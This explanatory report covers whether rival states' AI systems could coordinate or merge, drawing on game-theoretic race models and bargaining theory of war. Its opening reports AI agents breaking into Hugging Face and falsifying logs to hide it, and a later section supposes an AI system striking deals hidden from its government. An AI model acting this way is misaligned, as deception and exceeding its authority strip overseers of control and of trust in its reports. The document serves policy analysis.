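# Could rival states' AI systems coordinate or merge into a single global authority?

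## What would it mean for national AI systems to merge?

A merger of national AI systems would end the competition between states over advanced AI by bringing the rival systems under one decision-maker by agreement, without any state winning outright. No such merger has happened, and most of what scholars can say about its prospects comes from game theory and the study of war, bargaining and treaties. The question became more relevant to practical politics in 2026. The United States and China are competing for the lead in AI, but in September they agreed to keep talking about its risks and to open a channel for reporting dangerous incidents, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Recent events show why they might want one. During a safety exercise, nearly 700 AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks without a person directing each step) built on OpenAI models broke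 into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and tried to hide it by falsifying logs. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Some writers expect much more than an incident channel and think AI will end great-power rivalry by agreement.

### National AI systems and singletons

A national AI system is an advanced AI system, or a group of them, that a state owns, directs or relies on for its power. The definition includes systems that a state only relies on because private companies build the leading American systems, and the US government still treats their success as a matter of national defence. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said in November 2026 that American laboratories had to keep their technological lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI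 decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A government that relies on a company's system would have to persuade or compel the company before signing the system away, so a deal between two states might depend on what a few firms will accept.

If national AI systems merged completely and left no outside rival, the result would be a singleton, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines in *What is a Singleton?* (2005) as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Among other things, that agency could prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and exert effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory.

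By Bostrom's definition, a singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine that nobody was strong enough to thwart. A treaty body would count if it could overpower any member that defied it, which no existing treaty body can do. Bostrom also includes cases with no central governing body. For example, followers of a moral code might treat one another better than they treat everyone else. If enough agents adopt the code, and can monitor and punish breaches, the holdouts gain by joining and the code may spread to everybody. Once the code is detailed enough to coordinate behaviour worldwide, it amounts to a singleton. Rival AI systems could in principle form a singleton this way, staying separate and keeping different goals while all following one self-enforcing set of rules.

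Under the same definition, a government of the whole Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies lay within reach. A merger of the American and Chinese systems would also not qualify if some third power could still resist it.

Inoue's *Governance Forms in the Age of Superintelligence* uses "singleton" more narrowly than Bostrom does, to mean one agent, either an AI system or the organisation controlling it, that monopolises overwhelming intelligence after a run of self-improvement. This definition covers only the winner of a race and excludes a singleton that states create by treaty. Bostrom's broader definition fits the question of merging better because it includes both.

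A singleton may be good, bad or neutral. Bostrom argues that it could solve problems that many independent powers cannot. It could end arms races, which are costly even without war, and stop one state or elite from using a decisive technological advantage to harm everyone else. His main worry is the loss of outside correction. When a state adopts a ruinous system today, competitors overtake it, neighbours may intervene, some of its people leave, and better-run societies offer an example to reformers. A bad singleton would face none of these pressures. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might reduce the hazard by deliberately preserving a variety of societies within itself, but this remedy depends on the singleton already being good.

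### How far could the joining go?

People use "merging" loosely for most of the arrangements between full rivalry and a singleton. The table sets out six degrees of joining and what a state gives up in each.

| Degree of joining | What the states set up | What each state gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Incident notification | A channel for warning each other of serious AI accidents | Secrecy about its own failures |
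| Common limits | Promises not to build or use certain systems | Freedom to act in the forbidden area |
| Shared monitoring | Inspectors or instruments at each other's data centres | Secrecy about its capabilities |
| Joint project | One programme with pooled staff, computing power and results | A separate lead over its partner |
| Common enforcer | A body with enough force of its own to compel obedience | The ability to defy the agreement or leave it |
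| One merged system | A single system that holds both sides' resources and pursues a compromise between their goals | Any AI system that serves it alone |

Even the first degree requires more than a telephone line. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring their major AI companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on a threshold for telling the other side, and probably assign technical staff to the job. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on accidents that seriously harm people or the economy, such as a hospital forced to close by a cyberattack that an AI system had launched by mistake. Sharing a warning has a small but real drawback for each state, since it reveals something about the system that caused the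 accident. Triolo thought that how long the channel lasted would depend on how the two sides protect such information.

Common limits restrict conduct. In Lima in 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Bessent described a wider limit after the November 2026 summit. By his account in AsiaOne, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that no major military operation should go ahead without human involvement. Such a limit is easy to accept, partly because it may forbid something that neither military wants to do anyway. It is also hard to verify from outside, and without verification each government judges its own compliance.

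Shared monitoring lets states check whether the others are keeping an agreement, which the arms-control literature calls verification. It is meant to prevent a breakout, a secret or sudden advance that breaks the agreement. But a state that opens its data centres also shows its rival where the valuable equipment is and how well it works, which would help a spy or a saboteur. A joint project goes further and removes the separate national lead, at least within the project. Each partner still keeps its own army and scientists, though, and could leave with whatever it had learned. Common limits, shared monitoring and a joint project are all forms of joint management, in which states share decisions over AI but remain the final authorities.

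Until there is a common enforcer, a state that regrets the bargain can leave and accept the consequences. An enforcer with enough force of its own can stop it from leaving, and if it can do that to every state on Earth, it already meets Bostrom's definition of a singleton. The AI systems need not have merged, since the enforcer could consist of human soldiers and officials. If the systems do merge, states give up control in a different way. Each side's goals survive in the compromise, with more or less weight, but a government that dislikes the result no longer has a separate system to recall.

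States need not take these steps in order. Two AI systems with enough freedom of action might merge while their governments are still arguing over notification thresholds, which raises the question of who would be party to a deal.

### Deals between states and deals between AI systems

In a deal between states about AI, governments make the promises, as they do in arms control deals about warheads. Officials negotiate, and other governments penalize cheating. AI might help, for instance by sifting monitoring data, but the commitment is still the state's. Both limits described above are deals of this kind, as is the incident channel.

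In a deal between AI systems, the systems themselves negotiate the terms and carry them out, perhaps through weapons or infrastructure they already run. A system could do this on behalf of its state, as a lawyer settles a case for a client. The government could then refuse the deal, provided it understood what its system had agreed to. A system could also make a deal in pursuit of goals that no government gave it, in which case it may have good reason to hide the deal from its government.

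The two kinds of deal can fail in different ways. Deals between states depend on people who leave office. The United States and China held a first intergovernmental dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but according to Asia Society, that channel did not continue after the change of administration in Washington. An AI system might keep a promise for longer than any administration lasts, but the deal would then depend on whether the system behaves as the other side expects and whether the leaders who rely on it are right to trust it. The Hugging Face break-in is only slightly relevant here. It suggests that large numbers of agents can take part in an operation and try to conceal it, but those agents all ran on one company's models, so they did not have to settle conflicting national interests, which is the hard part of any deal between rivals.

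### Equilibrium and two basic games

Game theory is the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A game has players, strategies each can choose, and payoffs, which are numbers that rank the outcomes for each player. A higher payoff means only that the player prefers that outcome, all things considered. In both games below, the players are two states, A and B, and each must choose whether to limit its AI programme or race.

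An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player would do better by changing only its own strategy. A cell of the table is an equilibrium if neither state would gain by switching while the other stayed put. An equilibrium need not be fair or desirable, and both players may dislike it.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting, whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Here, defecting means racing. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

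| | B limits | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A limits** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B limits, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by limiting. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by limiting. A does better by racing in both cases, and so does B, so the only equilibrium is the bottom right cell, where each state gets 1 although each could have had 3 if both had limited. Better relations would not help, because racing gives A one point more than limiting however much A trusts B. If A believes that B will limit with probability p, A expects 3p from limiting and 4p + (1 − p) = 3p + 1 from racing.

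In the trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt or assurance game, the only difference is that the payoff from racing alone falls from 4 to 2.

| | B limits | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A limits** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each state now wants to limit if it expects the other to limit, and to race if it expects the other to race. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) explains that this gives two equilibria, one where both cooperate and one where both defect. (In theory there is also a third, in which each state chooses by coin toss.) Trust does matter in this game, because A's best choice depends on p, the probability it assigns to B limiting. Limiting is worth 3p to A and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or p + 1, so A should limit if p is above one half.

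How closely the systems would need to join depends on which game the states are in. In the trust dilemma, monitoring that reassures each side about the other may be enough, because neither wants to cheat a partner that is keeping its word. In the prisoner's dilemma, a state that is assured its rival will limit can take advantage by racing, so the payoffs have to change. A common enforcer that took 2 points from any state that raced would change them enough. If its rival limited, a state would then get 2 from racing and 3 from limiting. If its rival raced, it would get −1 from racing and 0 from limiting.

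### Why a model is not a forecast

All of these results follow from the numbers in the tables, which are assumptions. The setting also assumes that each state acts as one person, has only two options, chooses once, and knows how its rival ranks the outcomes. Analysts who reason correctly can still disagree about which assumptions to start from. Abraham, Kavner and Moon refer to a prisoner's dilemma in the title of their RAND report, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also from RAND, begins with a single-shot prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China in which mutual cooperation yields the most growth and mutual sabotage is the equilibrium. Katzke and Futerman argue that the trust dilemma better describes a race to superintelligence because such a race is so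 dangerous.

A small change to an assumption can move a model from one camp to the other. Suppose that in the prisoner's dilemma above, any race, whoever runs it, carries a chance q of a disaster worth −6 to both states. The payoff from racing alone becomes 4(1 − q) − 6q, or 4 − 10q, while mutual restraint is still worth 3. Below a risk of 10 percent the game remains a prisoner's dilemma, and above it the game becomes a trust dilemma. The true risk can't be calculated from the model, and the two leaders may disagree about it. If one leader believes it is 5 percent and the other believes it is 15, the first leader's state will race whatever its rival does. The second leader would have preferred mutual restraint, but that state then does best to race too.

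## What kind of game is an AI race between states?

The payoffs to each state determine which game they are playing. Researchers who model AI races derive these payoffs from more basic quantities, such as the size of a state's lead, the speed it gains by neglecting safety, and the harm an accident would do. They agree about most of the game theory but disagree about these quantities. Depending on the values they assume, the race is a prisoner's dilemma, a trust dilemma, or a game in which one state would stop even if the other carried on.

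### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out the model that much of the later work extends. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is set at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and each team chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. The enmity e ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

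Because safety counts against the score, every team is tempted to cut it. Suppose there are n teams and none knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth se more than losing. But the team wins one time in n, and when it does, the cut adds ε to the chance of a disaster. In equilibrium the gain and the loss balance, which gives a safety level of s = μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. Safety falls as enmity (e) grows and as more teams enter. It rises with μ, because cutting safety improves a team's chance of winning less when capability matters more.

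Armstrong and colleagues conclude that joint projects could make the race safer by reducing enmity and the number of competitors. But they found one case in which extra teams make the race safer, which is when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. Only weak teams then take large risks, and a weak team is less likely to win a crowded race.

### Does it help to know how the rival is doing?

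Their most surprising result concerns information. The table shows the chance of disaster that their formulas give for two teams in two different settings.

| What each team knows | Capability matters a lot, full enmity (μ = 2, e = 1) | Capability matters little, half enmity (μ = 0.5, e = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 50% |
| Only its own | 33% | 78% |
| Everybody's | 42% | 67% |

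The race is safest in both columns when teams don't know anyone's capability, even their own. Once everyone's capability is public, the leading team can take only as much care over safety as its lead allows, so in a close race it takes almost none. Public knowledge can be more or less safe than private knowledge, depending on the setting, and it is safer in the right-hand column.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, found that the warning about information comes partly from assuming that the highest score always wins. Their model includes luck. If two states have scores k₁ and k₂ after subtracting safety, the first wins with probability e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂)), where m measures how decisive a small lead is. With a lead of 0.5, a state wins 62 percent of the time when m is 1 and 99 percent when m is 10.

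Publishing capabilities reduces competition between states that discover they are far apart in capability, but it leads states that discover they are close to cut safety drastically. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the first effect is usually larger, so public information is safer than private information unless the race is highly decisive. They expect a race to be decisive when the new technology is a further version of an existing one, and less so when developers still have to search widely for an idea that works. AI could fit either case, depending on whether larger versions of today's systems are enough. Monitoring between states could therefore ease a race or intensify it, since inspectors learn about capability as well as compliance.

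Better information would probably have slowed the race to build the atomic bomb, because the United States and Germany turned out to be far apart in their progress. As Emery-Xu and colleagues recount, Edward Teller feared that a nuclear reaction might ignite the atmosphere and privately urged the US government to delay while physicists did more calculations. The government went ahead, partly because it did not know how far Germany had got. Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that the Germans would fail.

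### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma?

Abraham and colleagues at RAND address more directly whether two states could stop racing if they wanted to. In their model, each of two countries chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated pace that takes resources away from reducing risk. One of them is certain to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. The country that develops it first receives A and the other receives B. If either country accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates comes first with probability x, which is less than one half.

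If A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, each country expects 6 when both keep to the baseline. A country that accelerates alone expects 8 − c, so it gains if c is below 2. In general, the game is a prisoner's dilemma when (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c. When it is less than c, the game is what Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, which has the same two equilibria as a trust dilemma. Their model therefore allows for both games, despite the title of their report.

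In this model, a state never holds back while its rival accelerates. Once one country accelerates, both lose c whatever the second country does. The second country expects 6 − c from accelerating and 4 − c from keeping to the baseline, so it accelerates however large c is. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the game would change if a second accelerating country made disaster more likely. Cooperation in the model is also limited, because one country still builds AGI and gets the larger payoff.

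*The Manhattan Trap* also concludes that the race is a trust dilemma, but uses a different argument. Katzke and Futerman accept, for the sake of argument, the two assumptions behind the case for racing. The first is that artificial superintelligence (ASI), an AI far better than people at nearly all mental work, would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, even over a nuclear power. The second is defensive realism, the theory that states act above all to survive. Katzke and Futerman argue that these assumptions together make racing a bad idea.

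A state that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent to a rival's AI project has a reason to attack before the project is finished. The state building the system could also lose control of it, which would threaten that state's existence because the system would be stronger than any army. Loss of control is more likely if the system's abilities grow very fast, as they would have to for the advantage to be decisive. Even if the state stays in control, the few people who run the system could overpower everyone else in the country. Mutual restraint avoids all three dangers, so Katzke and Futerman give it a payoff of 10 for each state, compared with 1 for mutual racing.

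The two readings differ over whether the prize and the danger grow together. Abraham and colleagues treat them as independent, and list this among the limits of their model. If the prize and the danger are independent, a large enough prize always produces a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman think that whatever makes the prize enormous makes the danger enormous too. Suppose in the RAND model that the danger is a fixed fraction of the prize, so that c = k(A − B). The condition for a prisoner's dilemma becomes 0.5 − x > k, which does not depend on the size of the prize, so higher stakes would be no argument for racing.

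They also differ over what states want. A state that wants only to survive has no reason to cheat, because it gains nothing from dominating a rival that has agreed to hold back. But if a state wants dominance for its own sake, it does have a reason to cheat, and the prisoner's dilemma can return. Similarly, the danger of concentrated power may not deter a leader who expects to be one of the few in control.

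Even a state that cares only about survival may race if it doubts that its rival will hold back. In an example from *The Manhattan Trap*, the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds ASI, and a 20 percent chance that China will build ASI if the United States holds back. It considers any outcome of China building ASI as ruinous as losing control, so it builds because that is the smaller risk. It would hold back if some arrangement brought the chance of China building ASI below 10 percent.

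*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post, gives a formula for the level of risk that turns a prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma. In the formula, a mutual pause is worth 0, winning is worth W, and a disaster is worth −D. If a state builds alone and the chance of disaster is q, its expected payoff is (1 − q)W − qD, which is negative when q exceeds W/(W + D). The race therefore becomes a trust dilemma above a 10 percent chance of disaster if disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and above 50 percent if the two are equally large. The post notes that Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, and Elon Musk have both put the chance at 10 percent or more. However, neither decides policy for a state. A reader also replied that the prize could be far larger than the post assumes, for instance to a leader who hopes that ASI will greatly lengthen his own life.

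The payoff from losing the race does not appear in that formula because a state in a mutual pause would not lose by keeping to it. But the more a state fears losing, the more it has to trust its rival before it pauses. With W = 1, D = 9 and q = 20 percent, a state that values losing at −1 should pause if it is more than 44 percent sure that its rival will too. If it values losing at −3, it has to be more than 62 percent sure. The game is a trust dilemma in both cases, but it is harder to escape in the second.

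Root, whose model includes sabotage as a choice, tested several additions to a basic prisoner's dilemma. Powerful new weapons, repeated rounds and the chance to strike first all made the competition worse. Conditions for cooperation could appear only after Root added dangers that build up over time, such as misuse, the spread of the technology, and systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend. In both RAND papers, the main hope for cooperation comes from a danger the two states share.

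### When the loser gets almost nothing

Tan (2025) argues in *The Suicide Region* that a shared danger may not restrain anyone. Under ordinary investment theory, firms should delay when a technology is very uncertain, because they can let a rival make the expensive mistakes first. But waiting does not protect a state if its rival's mistake would ruin everybody. Tan also assumes that whoever comes second in the race to AGI gets almost nothing.

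A simplified version of the argument supposes that somebody will deploy AGI. If it causes no disaster, it is worth V to the leader and S to the follower. With probability q it does cause a disaster, and each loses D. Deploying also reduces the leader's payoff by I. The leader therefore expects (1 − q)V − qD − I and the follower expects (1 − q)S − qD. The difference is (1 − q)(V − S) − I, which does not depend on D.

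With V = 10, S = 0, I = 2, q = 30 percent and D = 100, the leader expects −25 and the follower expects −30. Each side would rather lead, even though the leader also expects a large loss. If D were ten times larger, both would expect to lose much more, but leading would still be better by 5. Tan calls the range of conditions that produce this result the suicide region, and concludes that smaller disasters would not deter states from racing as long as the winner still takes everything.

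Two changes could make waiting worthwhile again. First, the follower could keep a larger share. If S were 8 in the example, the advantage of leading would be 1.4, less than the cost of deploying, so each side would rather follow. Second, the state that caused a disaster could bear more of the loss than others do. That extra loss would not cancel out when a state compares leading with following. This second change is difficult between sovereign states because someone would have to be able to collect from the offender.

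The cancellation also depends on the assumptions that somebody will deploy and that waiting does not reduce the chance of ruin. If both states wait, neither suffers the disaster, and D matters again. Tan's argument is therefore strongest for a state convinced that its rival will deploy regardless, and much weaker for two states that can convince each other they will pause.

According to Tan, leaders can also speed up because they think their own safety work is better than their rival's and see getting there first as a way to prevent disaster. If both leaders think so, both accelerate, increasing the danger they meant to reduce.

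### Four worlds

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, bring most of these quantities into one model, and theirs does allow a state to stop alone. Two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, each choose to race to ASI or to pause. Four variables decide what they do:

- The capability gap, Δ, is the frontrunner's lead in such things as computing power and research. It is 0 when the two are level.
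- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 to 1. A state that wins safely gets 1, and one that loses safely gets 1 − W, so at W = 1 the loser gets nothing.
- The cost of uncontrolled ASI, C, falls on both states. It is measured against the benefit of a safe win, so C = 3 means that losing control is three times as bad as winning is good.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, blurs the link between capability and victory.

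If both states make the same choice, the frontrunner wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), the formula Emery-Xu and colleagues use, with 1/σ in place of m. A state that races against a pausing rival multiplies its odds of winning by e^(0.15/σ), so racing helps less when uncertainty is high. Between equals, a state that races alone wins 82 percent of the time at σ = 0.1 and 68 percent at σ = 0.2. The chance of catastrophe is 15 percent if the winner raced and zero if it paused.

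Roussel and colleagues then ask how large C must be for each state to prefer pausing, both when its rival pauses and when its rival races. The answers define four possible worlds.

| World | What the frontrunner does | What the laggard does |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Pauses | Pauses |
| Trust | Pauses if it expects the laggard to | Pauses if it expects the frontrunner to |
| Subversion | Pauses | Races, hoping to overtake |
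| Preemption | Races | Races |

For two equal states, the frontrunner and laggard have the same thresholds, and Subversion cannot arise. Their formulas then give these ranges for C:

| Setting | Both race | Trust dilemma | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, low uncertainty (W = 1, σ = 0.1) | Below 1.59 | 1.59 to 8.86 | Above 8.86 |
| Winner takes all, more uncertainty (W = 1, σ = 0.2) | Below 0.76 | 0.76 to 2.16 | Above 2.16 |
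| Smaller winner's advantage, low uncertainty (W = 0.7, σ = 0.1) | Below 0.81 | 0.81 to 5.91 | Above 5.91 |

More uncertainty or a smaller prize for winning makes a pause possible at a lower cost of disaster, C. If the frontrunner leads by 0.2 in the first of these settings, it pauses while the laggard races when C is between 1.35 and 3.56. The frontrunner already has an 88 percent chance of winning if both pause, so it has little to gain from taking a risk. The laggard has only a 12 percent chance, which it can raise by giving up safety.

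A laggard need not behave this way. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of risky technology races, a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, leaves the risky technology alone unless it catches up with the leader. Pausing is therefore riskier for a frontrunner when the laggard is both hostile and capable.

Roussel and colleagues chose the 15 percent figure after looking at surveys of researchers, but no survey produced it. Median forecasts put the chance of human extinction at around 5 percent, between 38 and 51 percent of researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of outcomes that bad, and an earlier survey put the chance of a bad or extremely bad result at 31 percent. Fifteen percent is a reasonable choice from that range, but none of these figures measures how much danger racing adds compared with pausing. Lowering the figure from 15 to 5 percent, with the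 winner taking all and σ at 0.1, raises the lower threshold for equal states from 1.59 to 2.93.

The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a prohibition on superintelligence. The mathematics does not depend on either fact, but two features of the model affect how widely its conclusion applies. First, someone always wins, even when both states pause, so the "moratorium" is a slow and perfectly safe race. Second, Roussel and colleagues describe the model's uncertainty as doubt about whether ASI is possible, but in the formulas it represents only luck in who gets there first.

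### An illustration with numbers

A simpler example, invented for this report, shows where such thresholds come from. Two equal rivals compete for a prize worth 1, which they share if both pause. Each state that races adds an independent 15 percent risk of a disaster, in which each side loses C and nobody gets the prize. If there is no disaster, a lone racer takes the whole prize, while two racers have equal chances of winning it.

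When both states race, the chance of avoiding disaster is 0.85 × 0.85, or about 72 percent, and the chance of disaster is about 28 percent. Each side's expected share of the prize is half of 72 percent, or 36 percent.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 0.5, 0.5 | −0.15C, 0.85 − 0.15C |
| **A races** | 0.85 − 0.15C, −0.15C | 0.36 − 0.28C, 0.36 − 0.28C |

If B pauses, A does better by racing when 0.85 − 0.15C is more than 0.5, or when C is below 2.33. If B races, A does better by racing when C is below 2.83. So when C is below 2.33, racing is best whatever the rival does, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. When C is between 2.33 and 2.83, each state does best by matching the other, and the game is a trust dilemma. When C is above 2.83, pausing is best whatever the rival does.

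At C = 2.5, in the middle range, each state gets 0.5 if both pause and −0.33 if both race. The stakes are high, but there is little temptation to cheat, because a state that races while its rival pauses gets 0.475, slightly less than if both pause. Even so, a state should pause only if it is at least 63 percent sure that its rival will too.

The range for the trust dilemma is much narrower here than in the model by Roussel and colleagues, largely because of how the risks combine. In their model, only the winner's carelessness matters, so a second racer adds no danger and a state has less reason to stop alone. Here, a second racer adds almost as much danger as the first. If the two risks added up to 30 percent, both thresholds would be 2.33 and there would be no trust dilemma. Each state would switch directly from racing whatever the other does to pausing whatever the other does. A small technical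 assumption about how accident risks combine can therefore determine whether trust between governments matters.

The thresholds also depend heavily on how much risk each racer adds. If each added 5 percent instead of 15, racing would be best up to C = 9, and at 1 percent, up to C = 49.

### Whose estimate of the cost?

All these calculations assume that both states know C, although leaders may disagree about it, as they may about the risk. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that their model is limited because it gives both countries the same view of the benefits and risks. Roussel and colleagues also leave differing beliefs for later work.

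Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost is rising. They cite the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, which drew over 30,000 signatures. They also cite a poll in which 61 percent of Americans said that AI threatens humanity's future, but they present no polling from China. They point to government actions as well, such as the declaration that 28 countries signed at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit and the agreement that eleven countries and the European Union had reached by May 2024 to form a network of AI safety institutes. This is fair evidence that more people are worried, but weaker evidence about C, since a government can fund a safety institute and still think that losing the race would be worse than the risk of running it.

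Two leaders could agree about how bad a disaster would be and still have different values of C, because C is the harm of the disaster divided by the value of the prize. Suppose both put the harm at 10 on a common scale. If A's leader values supremacy at 5 and B's leader values it at 2.5, C is 2 for A and 4 for B. In the illustration above, A then races whatever B does and B pauses whatever A does, so B gets no share of the prize and faces a 15 percent chance of disaster. If B's leader valued supremacy at 4 instead, C would be 2.5 for B, and B would race too, but only because A does.

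## Why do rivals fail to reach deals that would benefit both?

In the race models, each state can only race or pause, but real governments can also bargain. A state that fears disaster more than its rival does could offer the rival money, security guarantees or a larger share of what AI produces in return for pausing. If such a deal would leave both sides better off than racing, their failure to agree is puzzling. Political scientists have long studied the same puzzle about war.

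### The bargaining range

The political scientist James Fearon argues in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that because war is costly, both sides would do better to agree beforehand to whatever settlement it would produce. An explanation of a war between rational leaders therefore has to show what kept them from a deal that both preferred, as well as why each hoped to gain from fighting.

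Suppose two states are dividing $100. Either can start a war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is worth $30 to each side (half of $100, minus $20), so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30. More generally, suppose the prize is worth 1, state A wins a war against state B with probability p, and war costs them c_A and c_B respectively. A prefers any share above p − c_A to fighting, and B prefers any deal that leaves A with less than p + c_B. The settlements between those two limits form the bargaining range. Its width is c_A + c_B, the total cost of the war, so a more destructive war leaves more room for agreement.

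The result assumes that neither side enjoys fighting for its own sake, that the prize can be divided, and that leaders do not love gambling. A leader who prefers an even chance of everything to a certain half might turn down every split. Fearon doubts that many leaders have been like this, though he says Hitler may have been.

The same reasoning applies to racing. In the earlier illustration, where each of two equal racers adds a 15 percent risk of disaster, suppose that disaster is as bad as the prize is good (C = 1). If talks fail and both race, each expects a payoff of 0.08, so both prefer any division that gives each side more than 8 percent of the prize. At C = 2.5, the expected payoff from racing is negative, and both prefer any division to racing. With these numbers, many deals are acceptable to both sides, and the difficulty is finding one or keeping to it. Fearon considers three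 possible causes of failure: private information, commitment problems and stakes that cannot be divided.

### Hidden strength

If both states in the $100 example are certain they would win, each values war at $80, and no split can satisfy both. Even without certainty, no split can satisfy both once each side puts its own chance of winning above 70 percent.

Fearon argues that fully rational leaders with the same information would agree about the odds of winning a war, so if they disagree, at least one must know something the other doesn't. Secrecy alone does not explain war, since both sides could gain by sharing what they know, but they hold back because each also wants good terms. A weak state gets a better deal by seeming strong, and a strong state may hide its strength to keep the advantage of surprise. In one of Fearon's models, state B can announce how willing it is to fight before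 state A makes a demand. A ignores the announcement because B would say whatever led to the smallest demand, true or not. B can make its claim more believable with a costly action, such as mobilising troops, but the actions that convince a rival often increase the danger of war.

The 1904 war between Russia and Japan shows why rivals may struggle to share information that could help them reach a deal. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while Japan's chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces in the region and knew how much its own army had improved. Sharing this might have persuaded Russia to compromise. But Russia had no reason to believe Japan if it simply announced that it was strong, and explaining how it planned to win would have helped Russia stop it.

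A state with a secret lead in AI would face a similar problem. If it proved that its system could break into a rival's military networks, it would also show the rival which weaknesses to repair. A state that is behind could hint at a secret programme, and its rival might be unable to rule one out.

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies Fearon's theory to a conflict between people and AI systems with goals of their own. He argues that an AI system's strength is unusually hard to judge because test scores do not translate into a chance of victory, developers have little insight into how a system will pursue its goals, and nobody has fought such a war before. These reasons also apply to rival states, to the extent that their power depends on AI. Goldstein acknowledges that two equally uncertain sides could still agree on the odds, so he adds that AI systems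 and people may interpret the same evidence differently. That argument is weaker for two states that build their AI systems with similar methods and still leave decisions to people.

But better information would not always lead to a deal. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, points out that in the usual models of hidden information, a state that knew exactly what would satisfy its rival would always rather concede it than fight, however much it had to give up. The approach to the Second World War does not fit this pattern. For much of the 1930s, British leaders were unsure of Hitler's aims and made concessions, but they became more willing to fight as his aims became clearer to them. Something other than uncertainty must have prevented a settlement.

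### When power is about to shift

Suppose A and B are dividing a prize worth 100 now and 400 later. A's AI programme is growing faster than B's, so A would win a war with probability 0.6 now and 0.9 later. A war at either time would leave each side 10 worse off, and the winner of a war now would get both parts of the prize.

| | A expects | B expects |
|---|---|---|
| War now, over all 500 | 0.6 × 500 − 10 = 290 | 0.4 × 500 − 10 = 190 |
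| War later, over the remaining 400 | 0.9 × 400 − 10 = 350 | 0.1 × 400 − 10 = 30 |

Any deal that gives B between 190 and 210 leaves both sides better off than war now. For example, B could take 100 now and 100 later, leaving 300 for A. But once A has grown stronger, it can get 350 by fighting, so it will not settle for 300. B can then expect at most 50 later, so even if A gives it the whole 100 now, B ends up with no more than 150. B can get 190 by fighting immediately, so it fights, and both states do worse than under the deal.

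This is a commitment problem. It arises even though neither state has hidden anything or misjudged the odds. B may fight without fearing an attack. Fearon stresses that a declining state fights to avoid the peace terms it would have to accept once its rival was stronger.

If A could make a binding promise not to take back the later 100, B would receive 200 in total and have no reason to fight. A would want to make that promise, because it would get 300 instead of 290.

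This problem is the same for governments and AI systems. A more intelligent negotiator might find the range from 190 to 210 faster, but in this example both sides already know it. A lacks a way to bind its future self, so the devices that might let AI systems do this are very important.

Powell gives a general condition for this kind of failure. The declining side fights if what its rival could get by war will rise by more than peace would save. In the example, what A could get by war rises by 60, from 290 to 350, while peace saves only the 20 that the two sides would together spend on fighting. They could make a deal if A's later chance of winning were below 0.8 instead of 0.9, because the increase would then be less than 20, or if each side had to spend more than 30 on fighting.

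In Powell's analysis of a longer rivalry, the declining state fights if its rival's chance of winning is about to rise by more than d/(1 − d), where d is the fraction of everything at stake that war would destroy. This threshold assumes that both states care a great deal about the future and that the balance of power shifts once.

| Share of the prize that war would destroy | Rise in the rival's chance of winning that leads to war |
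|---|---|
| 10% | More than 11 percentage points |
| 20% | More than 25 points |
| 30% | More than 43 points |
| 40% | More than 67 points |
| 50% | No possible rise is enough |

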